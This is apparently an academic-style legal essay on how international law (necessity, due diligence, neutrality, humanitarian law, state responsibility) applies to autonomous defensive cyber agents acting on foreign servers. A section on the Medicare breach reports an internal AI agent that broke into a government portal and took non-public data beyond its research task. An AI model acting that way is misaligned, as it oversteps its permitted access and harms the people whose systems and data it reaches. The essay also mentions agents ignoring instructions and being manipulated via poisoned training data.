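Arimatsu and Schmitt answer the broader objection by stressing how demanding the conditions are. They also warn that if states can't get help from allies under necessity, they will be tempted to describe serious cyber operations as armed attacks so that they can call on their allies in self-defence, which would be more dangerous. The same reasoning supports keeping the plea of necessity available at all. Schmitt is partly defending his own Manual, but the point about incentives is a good one.

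Lahmann is less willing to extend the plea to allies. In his hypothetical case, Norway has hours to stop malware from bursting a gas pipeline and has traced the attack to a server near Moscow, but lacks the code to get in, which the United States has. He argues that the United States could not run the operation itself, because only the state in peril may plead necessity. Whether it could give Norway the code depends on whether necessity makes an act lawful or merely excuses it, a question the Commission left open. He leans towards allowing such help. The distinction between acting and assisting could decide whether a small state may borrow an ally's defensive agent, since continuing to operate the agent looks more like action by the ally than assistance.

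Neither side was writing mainly about autonomous agents, but agents strengthen Schaller's objection, because a plea meant for rare emergencies would no longer be exceptional if software relied on it every week. Stroppa cites France's position that invoking necessity must be a political decision made case by case, not systematically. After the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and Britain bombed the wreck, states agreed on a convention with procedures for such emergencies, including consultation, notification and compensation. Schaller wants something similar for cyber incidents, perhaps starting with a voluntary code. This would suit software quite well, since an agent could easily send C a notice and a record of the evidence at the moment it acted.

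### What an agent could check in time

Stroppa thinks that agents can't yet apply the law on countermeasures or necessity, partly because nobody can encode human judgement in a program. That reason is less convincing now that AI models can weigh qualitative evidence. But improving the model doesn't reveal what else runs on a server in C if nobody outside the hosting company knows, and the ability to form a judgement doesn't give a model the authority to make a political decision for A.

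Much of the work can nevertheless be divided between people who decide in advance and software that checks facts during the attack.

| Condition | Decided beforehand by people | Checked by the agent during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The agreement with the host state | Whether it covers this network and action, and is still in force |
| Countermeasure: wrongful act by a state | Which state is responsible for an established campaign | Whether the new attack matches that campaign |
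| Countermeasure: demand to stop | The demand itself | Whether A has made it and the attack continues |
| Countermeasure: proportionality | How much damage a response may do | Damage so far and the likely effect of each response |
| Necessity: essential interest and grave peril | Which systems count, and how much failure is grave | Which systems are failing, and how fast |
| Necessity: only way | The order of milder steps, and how long to wait for the host | Whether those steps have failed and the host has replied |
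| Necessity: no serious harm to the host | Which kinds of machine are off limits | Known users of the target, though some will stay hidden |
| Necessity: no contribution | Whether A's own security is adequate | Nothing useful |

The agent's matching could be wrong, and an error about the responsible state would make a countermeasure unlawful. Consent is the easiest ground to check because the agent only has to compare a proposed action with written terms, although location databases could list a machine in the wrong country. A standing agreement is therefore A's best option for the router in B.

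To act on the server in C, A would have to rely on necessity, and it is least able to check the condition about harm to C. If the agent can't find out who else depends on the server, the cautious choice is to leave it alone. Arimatsu and Schmitt would resolve such doubts against the acting state.

France insists on case-by-case decisions, but that need not mean a minister approves every command. During a particular campaign against A's hospitals, a minister could authorise the agent to disable one identified server within the next 48 hours if isolation fails and C doesn't respond. That is arguably still a decision about a specific case. A general instruction to disable any foreign server that threatens a hospital is much harder to describe that way.

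## What the host state owes: due diligence and neutrality

State A would not need to act on the server in C if C switched it off. Whether C must do so depends on *due diligence*, a state's duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used to harm other states. Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. In an international armed conflict, the older law of neutrality also applies to states that stay out of the fighting.

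### Knowledge, serious harm and feasible measures

In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and warned nobody. Under the 1949 judgment, a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. The court inferred Albania's knowledge from the circumstances, including its close watch on the channel, since control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge.

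Rules 6 and 7 of the Tallinn Manual apply this duty to cyber operations. Rule 6 covers operations that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for it. Rule 7 requires the host state to take all feasible measures to end them. In the Manual's reading, the duty does not extend to prevention, so a host does not have to monitor its networks for misuse.

States disagree on whether a host must actually know about an operation to breach its duty. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, which collects national positions, quotes Norway's view that a host can be in breach if it should have known, and that this is more likely when the malware is well known than when it is new. New Zealand's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) would require actual knowledge, if the duty bound states at all. Mario Oyarzábal told his colleagues on the International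 Law Commission that better technology raises the standard of what a state should know (*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, 2026). If he is right, a state that scans its own networks with AI agents will find it harder to claim it didn't know about an operation than a state that doesn't monitor its networks.

The harm also has to be serious. Denmark excludes inconvenience and minor disruption, while the Czech Republic gives serious consequences for healthcare facilities as an example of harm that could qualify. The attack on A's hospitals would surely be serious enough.

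Which measures are feasible depends on the host state. Canada would not expect a state with limited technical means to respond to an attack it had failed to detect, but would expect a response once the state knew of it. Austria expects the host at least to inform the victim. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023) records several participants' view that a host willing but unable to act is not a lawful target for countermeasures, while one that is able but unwilling is in breach.

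The African Union and Norway, among others, extend the duty to attacks that only pass through a state's territory, so it would cover the router in B as well as the server in C. The Netherlands considers that it could ask another country to shut down servers without first showing that any state was behind the attack. That fits the hospital example, in which nobody knows who operates the server.

### A binding duty or a voluntary norm

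France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland treat due diligence as binding in cyberspace. Costa Rica, Denmark and Ireland took the same view in 2023, and Austria, the Czech Republic and the African Union, which has 55 members, did so in 2024. The United Kingdom, the United States and Israel do not think a binding rule exists. New Zealand updated its position in June 2025 and remained "not yet convinced". Canada is studying the question.

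The British argument relies on a norm that a UN group of governmental experts adopted in 2015, under which states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means. Because states have called this norm non-binding, Britain sees too little state practice to establish a rule of customary law. Canada does not accept that inference, because states can agree on a voluntary norm without ruling out a binding one on the same subject.

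Israel objects that due diligence developed largely in environmental law, where a government can regulate a polluting power plant, whereas most of cyberspace is private and decentralised. This is a good argument against requiring states to prevent every attack, but a weaker one against requiring them to stop one identified server after a warning, because a government can usually order a hosting company on its territory to suspend a customer. Estonia supports a due diligence duty, arguing that without it victims would be defenceless against attacks they cannot attribute to a state.

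In *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, Coco and de Souza Dias criticise the all-or-nothing form of this debate and describe a patchwork of protective obligations instead. On that approach, a host state might have obligations under human rights law or the rules on transboundary harm even if no general cyber rule existed.

The two camps are closer on what should happen after a warning. The United States believes a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it, and New Zealand expects a response in proportion to the state's capacity. The camps differ more on the consequences if C ignores the warning. If the duty binds C, C has committed a wrong, and Denmark and Switzerland accept that A may take countermeasures against C, subject to the usual conditions. If the duty is only a norm, A can protest or retaliate in unfriendly but lawful ways, such as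 expelling diplomats.

Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, review the 2021–2025 UN working group, which was open to all member states, and find no consensus on whether the duty of due diligence binds states or on its precise limits. The International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme in 2025. According to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the Commission's special rapporteur acknowledges in a first report that the duty's legal character is unclear. As of 2022, the third edition of the Tallinn Manual was planned for 2027.

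### A host that has had seconds to act

Suppose A's agent detects the attack at 02:00:00, sends C a warning at 02:00:02 and disables the server at 02:00:05. C had no time to read the warning, so it did not breach its duty of due diligence, and A cannot justify disabling the server as a response to such a breach.

The Corfu Channel judgment gives some idea of how much time is enough. The court noted that almost two hours passed between the Albanian lookouts' report of the British ships and the first explosion, and considered this ample time for a warning. But Albania only had to signal to ships within sight, whereas C would have to check A's evidence, find out which company owns the server and get it suspended, perhaps with a court order.

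C might already be in breach when the attack starts, for example if it never answered a complaint A made about the same server a month earlier, or did nothing after security companies published the server's address. People in A would know this before the attack and could record it for the agent. Even then, A's countermeasure would have to be proportionate to the injury from C's failure to act, which may be much smaller than the injury from the attack. France also rules out using force against a state merely because it failed to exercise due diligence.

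New Zealand took the position in its 2025 statement that territorial sovereignty does not prohibit necessary defensive measures with "minimally destructive effects" against malicious actors. Few other governments have been as explicit. A government that shares this view has less need to rely on C's failure to justify its actions. Deleting malware from the router in B would probably count as minimally destructive if the router still worked afterwards, but wiping a server might not.

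For most states, then, due diligence offers no legal support for acting within seconds. It becomes useful once A has contained the attack on its own networks and has some time to wait for C.

### Notice, contact points and deadlines

The UN group's 2021 report treats a state as having knowledge if it is aware of the wrongful act or "has been notified in good faith". A good warning can therefore trigger the duty, provided it reaches somebody who can act on it.

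The UN has a directory for this purpose. States nominate diplomatic and technical contacts whom other states can reach about a cyber incident. States agreed to create the directory in 2022, and it opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states (Dominioni, 2026, *Confidence-building measures*). By the time UNIDIR published *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, more than 120 states had joined, leaving up to about 70 UN members outside it.

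A few weeks after the launch, the UN's disarmament office ran the first "ping" test, e-mailing each contact and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. In March 2025 the office circulated an example message template and helped run the first simulation exercise. The template is voluntary. Some states have resisted turning the directory into a platform for sharing information in real time or resolving disputes, and some objected to using it to pass political judgement on other states' conduct.

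The 24-hour limit in the ping test applies only to confirming that a message arrived. There is no deadline for stopping an attack. At the UN's July 2026 meeting, Argentina warned that periodic tests alone would not make the directory succeed, because states also need enough confidence to use it when something happens. Vanuatu said the same few officials may have to run the directory, a round-the-clock network under the UN cybercrime convention, regional arrangements and direct links between technical response teams. It wanted clear guidance on which channel to use for what, because it said trust comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used" (United Nations transcript).

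A useful warning from A would give the server's address and the exact times of the traffic, because addresses get reassigned. It would include enough evidence for C to check the claim, describe the harm, and ask for something specific, such as suspending the server and preserving its disk. It would also need a digital signature, because otherwise an attacker could forge warnings to get uninvolved servers switched off.

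A could send the warning to the hosting company as well as to C's technical and diplomatic contacts. The company can probably act fastest, but warning it does not count as warning C. The technical contact may be able to act within the hour, and the diplomatic contact can speak for C if the two governments disagree.

The deadline would have to depend on the harm and the host's capacity. For a continuing attack on hospitals, A might ask C to acknowledge the warning within 30 minutes and suspend the server within three hours. A well-staffed agency could probably manage that, but a small island state might not be able to overnight. These figures are illustrative, and A and C would do better to agree on deadlines before any attack. If A warns that it will act itself unless C replies, C may see the warning as an ultimatum.

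Automation could also make warnings less effective. An agent that has found 2,000 relays could send 2,000 warnings in a second, and a team of five would learn to ignore them. It would be better to combine the warnings for each host and put the command servers first.

### What the acting state owes before it releases an agent

Due diligence normally concerns what others do from a state's territory. If state A's own agency runs the agent, the agent's actions are A's actions, and on Schmitt's view of sovereignty, an accident abroad can be a violation even if A was careful.

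The duty matters more if a company in A releases a defensive agent on its own initiative. A is then the host state, and C can warn it about the operation. If A lets the company continue, A risks breaching the same duty it wants C to observe.

Some states accept a wider obligation to prevent significant harm across borders. The International Law Commission set it out in 2001 for hazardous activities with physical consequences, such as a dangerous plant near a border. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least reduce the risk, even if the activity is lawful. Costa Rica also applies the obligation to non-physical digital harm. On that reading, A would owe C some care in designing an agent that acts abroad, including tests before release, a way to stop the agent quickly, and a contact who responds when a foreign operator, such as a hospital, reports a system failure.

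This is probably not settled law for software. Oyarzábal warns against treating environmental rules as a template for all of international law, because the result may be distorted. Margulies proposes a similar duty to take precautions when using countermeasures, but derives it from proportionality, which also limits self-defence. He thinks precautions already count as evidence, because a state that can show what it did to limit the effects is more likely to persuade a court that any excess was small. That is a good reason to keep records of the agent's design and testing, even if no treaty requires them.

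### Neutral states in wartime

Now suppose that A and state D are fighting an international armed conflict, and that D's armed forces operate the server in C. If C is not a party to the conflict, it is a neutral state. (B may have joined the war on A's side, in which case it is not neutral.)

Five rules in the Tallinn Manual deal with neutrality. In these rules, "belligerent rights" roughly means the warring states' right to conduct military operations.

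- Rule 150 forbids belligerents to direct such operations against cyber infrastructure in a neutral state.
- Rule 151 forbids them to conduct such operations from neutral territory, which includes taking control of a machine there remotely.
- Rule 152 forbids a neutral state knowingly to allow either side to do this from its territory.
- Rule 153 lets the injured belligerent take the measures needed to stop such use if the neutral fails to end it.
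- Rule 154 prevents a state from citing neutrality as a reason to disregard binding measures of the UN Security Council.

The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* states that the law of neutrality applies to cyber operations. It treats infrastructure in a neutral state as protected, whoever owns it, as long as the belligerents do not use it for their operations.

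Under Article 8 of the fifth Hague Convention of 1907, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using telegraph and telephone cables or wireless equipment on its territory. Any restrictions it does impose must apply equally to both sides. Most of the Manual's experts extended these rules to the internet, so C does not have to block D's traffic merely because it crosses C's networks.

A command server seems only partly different. D is running an attack from particular equipment in C, but the hosting company rents servers to anyone who pays, much as a telegraph company carried anyone's messages. The same convention forbids belligerents to move munitions across neutral territory, and lawyers disagree about whether malware in transit is more like a telegram or a shipment of munitions.

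Neutral states have been held to a standard of diligence since at least 1872. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and the ship sailed even though US diplomats had warned the British government about it. Arbitrators held Britain liable. The Government of Japan quotes their standard, under which a neutral owes diligence in "exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for the belligerents. Britain decided to detain the ship, but too late, so a state can fail in its diligence by responding too slowly to a good warning.

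Rule 153 comes closest in law to permitting A to act in C. In the example given in the Manual's commentary, a belligerent routes attacks through a server in a neutral state, and the victim may disable the server if the neutral state receives a complaint and does not end the attacks in time. The use of neutral territory must be serious, and A must normally notify C and give it a reasonable time to end it. A may act immediately only if the threat to its security is immediate and it has no feasible alternative in time.

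The table compares this with peacetime, on the view that due diligence binds C.

| Position of C | In peacetime | In a war between A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Could not have known | No breach, so A needs another legal ground | A may act only if the threat is immediate and nothing else would work in time |
| Has been told and is acting in time | No breach | A must wait, with the same exception |
| Is able to act but refuses | Breach, so countermeasures against C are possible | A may do what is necessary to end the use |
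| Is willing but unable to act | No breach | A may do what is necessary to end the use |

War makes the most difference in the last row. Rule 153 is meant to restore the balance between the belligerents, so A does not have to show that C was at fault. An agent still has difficulty relying on the rule, because it has to know that D is using the server. If criminals unconnected with D run the server, Rule 153 does not apply, even during a war.

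### Foreseeable harm to civilians

If A may act on the server, it must also follow international humanitarian law, the rules that limit harm in war. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, most states accept that these rules apply to cyber operations in armed conflict, but China, Cuba, Nicaragua and Russia have expressed reservations. The objectors argued that accepting the rules could legitimise military use of cyberspace. Supporters replied that the rules exist to protect civilians and do not legitimise war anywhere.

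Proportionality and the most detailed precautions apply to "attacks". New Zealand counts an operation as an attack if it causes death, injury, physical damage, or a loss of function equivalent to what a conventional attack would cause. Suspending a server for ten minutes would probably not qualify, but disabling it permanently might. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians covers all military operations, including those too mild to be attacks.

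An attack is disproportionate if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, not on what happened. Suppose 30 other customers share the hardware in C, and A estimates a 5% chance that one of them runs an ambulance dispatch system. A must count that risk even though it is small and A does not know which customer it might be. But there is no formula for weighing the risk against the hospitals the action may save.

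The duty to take precautions partly makes up for this. Before an attack, A must do everything feasible to verify that the server is a military objective, and choose a method that avoids or at least minimises harm to civilians. It must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is wrong or the harm would be excessive. For an agent, this could mean pausing the attacker's virtual server instead of flooding the whole machine, and checking for effects on its neighbours after each step.

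Margulies would also let a state count a repair it offers afterwards, such as a patch, as reducing the civilian harm caused by an attack. This is reasonable for lost data that the repair restores, but much less convincing for a patient who waited an hour for an ambulance. Proportionality is judged before the attack, so the patch would already have to exist, and be likely to reach the victims, when the agent acts.

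An attack elsewhere can also harm a neutral state. Suppose A disables a server in D and a clinic in C loses its records. The Manual's experts agreed that this does not violate neutrality if A could not have foreseen it. If A could have foreseen it, they would weigh the effect on C against A's right to fight effectively, and they doubted that states would give up a lawful attack because of trivial effects abroad. Their position is more lenient than Schmitt's view of sovereignty in peacetime. Margulies is stricter about self-defence and regards unintended spillover onto a third state's networks as an unlawful use of force.

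A test based on foreseeability could give a state a reason not to investigate the likely effects of its actions. The duty to gather information before an attack counters that incentive, but an agent reacting within seconds has little time to gather any.

People can do this work in advance when they know the target and have time to study it, as Stuxnet's designers did. Stuxnet was malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, outside any acknowledged armed conflict. It acted only where it found particular Siemens software, and it had a built-in end date of 24 June 2012. It still spread to computers in many other countries, although it did not cause the same damage there.

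A defensive agent may instead face an attack that nobody predicted, coming through a server whose other customers it cannot identify. Unless A has already assessed that server or that kind of target, nobody will have judged whether the harm to civilians in C would be excessive, and a person should do so before the agent acts.

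## Responsibility for an agent's mistake

Suppose state A's agent wipes the server in C, but the attack on the hospitals continues because the agent picked the wrong machine. The server belongs to a small accounting firm, and nobody in A chose it as a target. A is responsible to C if the agent's act counts as an act of A and breaks an obligation A owes to C. Under most governments' view of sovereignty, wiping a foreign server without consent can break such an obligation. Whether the act counts as A's depends mainly on who was running the agent.

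### How an agent's act becomes a state's act

The International Law Commission (2007) treats everything a state organ does in its official capacity as an act of the state, whether the organ is an army, a police force or a minor civilian agency. If A's cyber agency configured the agent and switched it on, the strike on the accounting firm is A's act.

State A remains responsible even if somebody at the agency disobeyed orders. In the *Caire* case of 1929, two Mexican officers had tried to extort money from a French national, taken him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means Mexico had given them. State A would likewise be responsible if an operator widened the agent's target list against instructions.

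Purely private conduct is different, but it can be hard to recognise. In a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, edited by Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), the legal scholar Samuli Haataja imagines an official who uses state malware against a competitor of the family business. He thinks this would probably still look like an act of the state, because the malware would use infrastructure associated with the state.

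A company's acts can also count as A's, for example if A's law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, as some countries do with firms that guard prisons. In an example Haataja takes from the Tallinn Manual, a state authorises a company to protect government networks by passive means only. If the company hacks back without permission, the state is still responsible, because the hacking was incidental to the job it gave the company. But the Commission notes that a law that merely allows people in general to defend themselves does not have this effect.

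Without such a law, A is responsible only if the company carried out the particular operation on A's instructions or under its direction or control. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that heavy subsidies and other support for the contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for all the rebels' acts. Supplying a company with a defensive agent is therefore not enough, but hiring the company to disable a particular botnet probably is. This test will matter for the US programme under which private firms carry out cyber operations for the government.

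A company may also go beyond what a state asked for. In another of the Manual's examples, a company under a state's control can't use the server it had planned to use, so it uses one in a third state without authorisation. The state is responsible for the use of that server, but not for any data the company also uses its access to collect about a business competitor.

If a company acts entirely on its own initiative, the strike becomes A's act only if A later acknowledges and adopts it; expressing approval is not enough. A's duty of due diligence may still apply.

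A might also borrow an agent from an ally, along with the government team that runs it. The team's acts count as A's alone only if the team works under A's exclusive direction and control. If the team acts on joint instructions from both governments, both are responsible.

### Unpredictable behaviour and human intent

An agent may do something that none of these people expected. Haataja discusses Mayhem, the program that won a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The competing programs had to patch flaws in their own software and exploit flaws in their rivals', with no human intervention. Mayhem's choices about which flaws to patch often surprised its developers.

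Haataja concludes that such surprises do not break the link with the state. He argues that people control autonomous software in advance by giving it a goal and a set of capabilities, and that whatever it then does is in pursuit of that goal. A could not escape responsibility by giving the agent legal personality under its own law either, because that depends on the agent's actual relationship with the state.

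Haataja's argument is partly out of date. He writes that a software agent cannot act outside its instructions because it cannot act contrary to its programming, but an agent built on a language model learns most of its behaviour in training and may ignore an instruction. His conclusion still holds for an agent that A's own agency runs. A state is responsible for officials who disobey orders, so it would be odd if it could avoid responsibility by using software that does the same.

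The conclusion is less certain for contractors. According to the Commission, a state is not responsible for conduct that was only peripherally associated with an operation and escaped the state's control. If A hires a company to disable one botnet and the company's agent attacks an unrelated server in C, A would argue that the agent had escaped its control, and C would argue that the agent was still carrying out its assigned task.

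Yazdinejad and colleagues write that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence "depend on identifiable human intent", which may be missing when an agent acts by itself. This is mostly wrong as a description of the law, because the Commission found no general requirement of intent. Although the bans on genocide and intervention require it, the rule on sovereignty does not, at least on Schmitt's reading. Due diligence depends on what the host state knew.

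According to the International Law Commission, an act of a state must involve some action or omission by a human being or group. For an autonomous agent, that would be the decision to release it with certain powers and limits, even if nobody approved the individual strike.

Marques, a legal researcher writing in March 2026, takes almost the opposite view to Yazdinejad and colleagues. He argues that opaque AI systems strengthen an existing trend towards judging cyber operations by their effects, causes and foreseeable risks. A state that releases an agent without adequate testing or supervision should be responsible for the predictable results. He counts manipulation by an adversary as predictable, because methods such as corrupting a model's training data are well known, and would make an exception only for highly sophisticated or unprecedented tricks. On this view, A would usually be responsible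 if an attacker provoked its agent into striking C. Marques is partly arguing for a trend he favours, and his examples mainly concern the use of force. His emphasis on foreseeable harm is also more lenient towards A than Schmitt's view, under which even an unforeseeable accident can violate sovereignty.

Yazdinejad and colleagues make a stronger case about private operators. They expect infrastructure companies to run most defensive agents, and a strike by such a company is often not the act of any state. The victim would then have to bring a claim against the company under national law.

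### Acting on an honest but mistaken belief

If A calls the strike a countermeasure, an honest belief that the server was attacking its hospitals is no defence. The Commission states that a government relying on its own assessment of the situation "does so at its own risk". In a 1978 case about air services between the United States and France, arbitrators remarked that each state establishes its own legal situation towards others. The Commission warns against reading this as permission to act on a mistaken belief, and the arbitrators went on to find that the United States was responding to a real breach by France.

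The Commission adds that the same applies to the other legal grounds, so a plea of necessity should also fail if A was wrong about the server. Arimatsu and Schmitt might be more lenient, because they would judge parts of that plea by what a reasonable state would have done.

Necessity can still help A if the server really was steering the attack and A met all the conditions, even though the accounting firm lost its files because it shared the hardware. The strike would not be wrongful, but Article 27 of the Commission's articles leaves open whether A should compensate C for material loss. Without compensation, the Commission explains, A could shift the cost of protecting itself onto "an innocent third State". Hungary accepted a duty to compensate when it pleaded necessity in the Danube case. There is no formula for the amount, so A and C would have to negotiate it.

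The excuse also lasts only as long as the peril. If A had been flooding the server with traffic, it would have to stop once the attack on the hospitals was over.

### What A would owe, and to whom

If the strike was wrongful, A must stop it and make full reparation. Ending one connection may not be enough, because other copies of the agent may still have the server on their target lists. C can also ask A to guarantee that the strike won't be repeated, if the circumstances call for it. The Commission notes that a state may not be able to give a firm guarantee, which seems especially likely when the agent's makers cannot fully predict its behaviour. A could more credibly promise to keep the agent off C's networks until A has found the fault.

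Full reparation means restoring, as far as possible, the situation that would have existed without the strike. A might have to help rebuild the server, pay for the firm's lost business and apologise to C. C can seek reparation even if nobody lost money. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, the tribunal found that France had injured New Zealand's dignity and prestige by breaking an agreement about the French agents who had sunk a ship in New Zealand.

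A does not have to pay for every consequence. If one of the firm's clients missed a tax deadline and eventually went bankrupt, a tribunal might well consider that loss too remote. The victim must also act reasonably to limit the damage. If the firm had a usable backup but waited a month to restore it, A would not have to pay for the losses the firm could have avoided.

The accounting firm would have trouble getting any of this money. The claim between states belongs to C, so the firm would have to persuade C's government to take it up. The firm might also have to try A's courts first, under the rule that victims must use available local remedies, although it is debatable whether this rule applies to a firm that had no previous connection with A. Suing A in C's courts would probably fail, because states generally enjoy immunity for their sovereign acts. If a contractor ran the agent and the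 firm could identify that contractor, the firm could try suing it.

Suing over a loss of a few thousand euros could easily cost more than it recovered. The firm's best hope is probably that A pays voluntarily without admitting fault. An ally such as B could improve on this by including a simple claims procedure in its standing agreement with A.

### Proving who did it

The firm first has to discover that A was involved. It can see only a server with an empty disk, which could also result from a criminal covering his tracks or a technician's mistake. Wiping the disk may also have destroyed the server's own logs.

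The rule about disobedient officials was partly a response to problems of proof. In 1898 the Spanish government argued that without it there would usually be "no practical way of proving" whether an official had acted on orders. Under the rule, C does not have to prove what A ordered, but it must still prove that A's agent wiped the server. That can be harder than identifying soldiers or police officers, who usually wear uniforms, because a covert cyber unit may rent servers under false names, as an attacker would. Haataja's chapter quotes the legal scholar Kimberley Trapp making a similar point about terrorist acts by secret service agents, who look like private citizens if they show no sign of official authority.

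Most of the useful evidence would be in state A, where the agent's records are held. Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that investigators can reconstruct an agent's reasoning only afterwards, from logs, records of the model's state and other data. State A may not have kept these records, or may classify them. It could also alter them, which tamper-evident logs are meant to reveal. An international court can infer facts from circumstances, as it did in the Corfu Channel case, but an empty disk in state C doesn't show which state was responsible. State C could take state A to the International Court of Justice only if both had accepted its jurisdiction.

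### The Medicare breach

A case from Australia shows how long a victim may wait to learn what an agent has done. The agent belonged to a private company and was not defending anything, and no public evidence suggests that a state was directing it.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline that draws on e-mails and text messages released through the Australian parliament. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes this as part of internal training and evaluation. The company told the government it had found no evidence of access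 to patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. It sent the notice to an e-mail address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the e-mail.

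Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised for the breach and its handling of the response. Its chief strategy officer later appeared before a parliamentary inquiry, and the company said it had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

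The agent did far more than a request to research medical spending would suggest, and OpenAI apparently took weeks to notice. Services Australia seems to have learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it. A government that had covertly struck a foreign server might have much less reason to report it, and any report it sent could just as easily go unread until the next day.

### Whether C would treat the mistake as an attack

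If C traces the strike to A, it may not believe the strike was a mistake. A deliberate strike could look exactly the same, and an explanation that A offers only after being caught will not be very convincing. C could respond with countermeasures if A's act was wrongful, but C too would then be acting at its own risk.

Haataja (2024) warns in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army, that automatic hacking back could escalate a conflict if the software's legal or factual assessments are wrong. He does not estimate how likely this is. No autonomous strike abroad has been publicly confirmed, so the evidence has to come from people's mistakes.

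In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. At least two fishermen died, and Britain and Russia came close to war. The Commission quotes Britain's demand for "security against the recurrence of such intolerable incidents". The two governments agreed to an international inquiry, and Russia paid compensation. In the Solar Sunrise case, US officials wrongly suspected Iraq but kept investigating and did not strike back.

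These are only two cases, and in both, people had time to find out what had happened. They would not have that time if C had its own defensive agent. C's agent might treat A's strike as an attack and respond within seconds, possibly against another bystander's machine, before anyone in either government knew of the mistake.

One wiped server in peacetime still seems unlikely to start a serious conflict. The risk is greater if the server belongs to C's armed forces, or if A and C are in a crisis and C is expecting an attack. A could reduce the risk by telling C about the strike immediately, and A's agent could send the message automatically. But this would reveal the operation, which A may be reluctant to do while nobody has traced the strike.

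## Persistent engagement and operations on allied networks

The US doctrine of *persistent engagement* calls for contesting adversaries continuously in cyberspace, including on foreign networks, without waiting for an attack. The strike on the accounting firm, by contrast, was a one-off response to an attack. Because adversaries' operations often run on machines in allied and uninvolved states, the doctrine can lead to US action on those machines.

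### The argument from constant contact

The doctrine grew out of work by the US scholars Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett. *The Collateral Frictions of “Defending Forward”*, Chin's background paper from Yale Law School, sets out their reasoning. A state that relies on deterrence tries to avoid contact by threatening to punish a rival that crosses a line. Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that this can't work in cyberspace, where networks are so interconnected that rivals' operations "always involve contact, whether it is recognized or not". Threats may still prevent the gravest attacks, but they do little to stop daily intrusions, so a state that wants to change how its rivals behave has to keep operating against them.

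US Cyber Command adopted this view in its 2018 vision, which calls for "continuously engaging and contesting adversaries". The Defense Department's strategy of the same year added the term "defend forward", meaning to disrupt or halt malicious activity at its source. The Department expected each disruption to use up adversaries' time and money, so that they would move resources from attack to defence. It also expected the two sides to reach an unspoken understanding over time about what each would tolerate.

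That last step is the weakest, because even if contact is constant, more of it will not necessarily calm anyone down. Jason Healey of Columbia University found the description of constant contact compelling, but warned that an adversary with cheap, easily repurposed tools might attack more. Chin adds that the United States has more systems to defend than its rivals, so it could lose a contest of costs.

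A more modest case for the doctrine doesn't depend on any unspoken understanding. Yamaguchi points out that interrupting an attack during its preparation wastes what the attacker has invested. Attackers also reuse methods and servers across a campaign, so exposing them early warns other potential victims. He identifies the first known operation under the new strategy as a 2018 action against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread disinformation on social media. Cyber Command reportedly took the agency offline on the day of the US midterm elections and during the vote count. The operation targeted the adversary itself rather than a bystander's server.

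The doctrine has outlasted two changes of president. According to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026), the Pentagon's 2023 strategy kept "defend forward". In RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, Erica Lonergan finds the White House strategy of March 2026 consistent with the offensive turn that began in 2018. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* likewise calls the 2026 strategy "an evolution rather than a rupture", but argues that it makes offensive operations a routine tool of statecraft.

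The military seems to have gained some freedom of action. In April, the head of Cyber Command told senators that the March strategy gives "additional operational latitude" (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). The same month, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, whose office was then preparing a new department strategy, told a House committee that a purely defensive posture was "no longer sufficient" (Sutton, 2026, *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*).

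### Why the doctrine leads into third countries

Cyber Command's 2018 vision calls for operating "as close as possible to adversaries and their operations". In *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies* (2019), the political scientist Max Smeets points out that this takes Cyber Command beyond both its own networks and its adversaries', to routers in Nairobi or servers in Denmark. The United States had long passed through such networks to spy, but by his account it now wants to disrupt things there.

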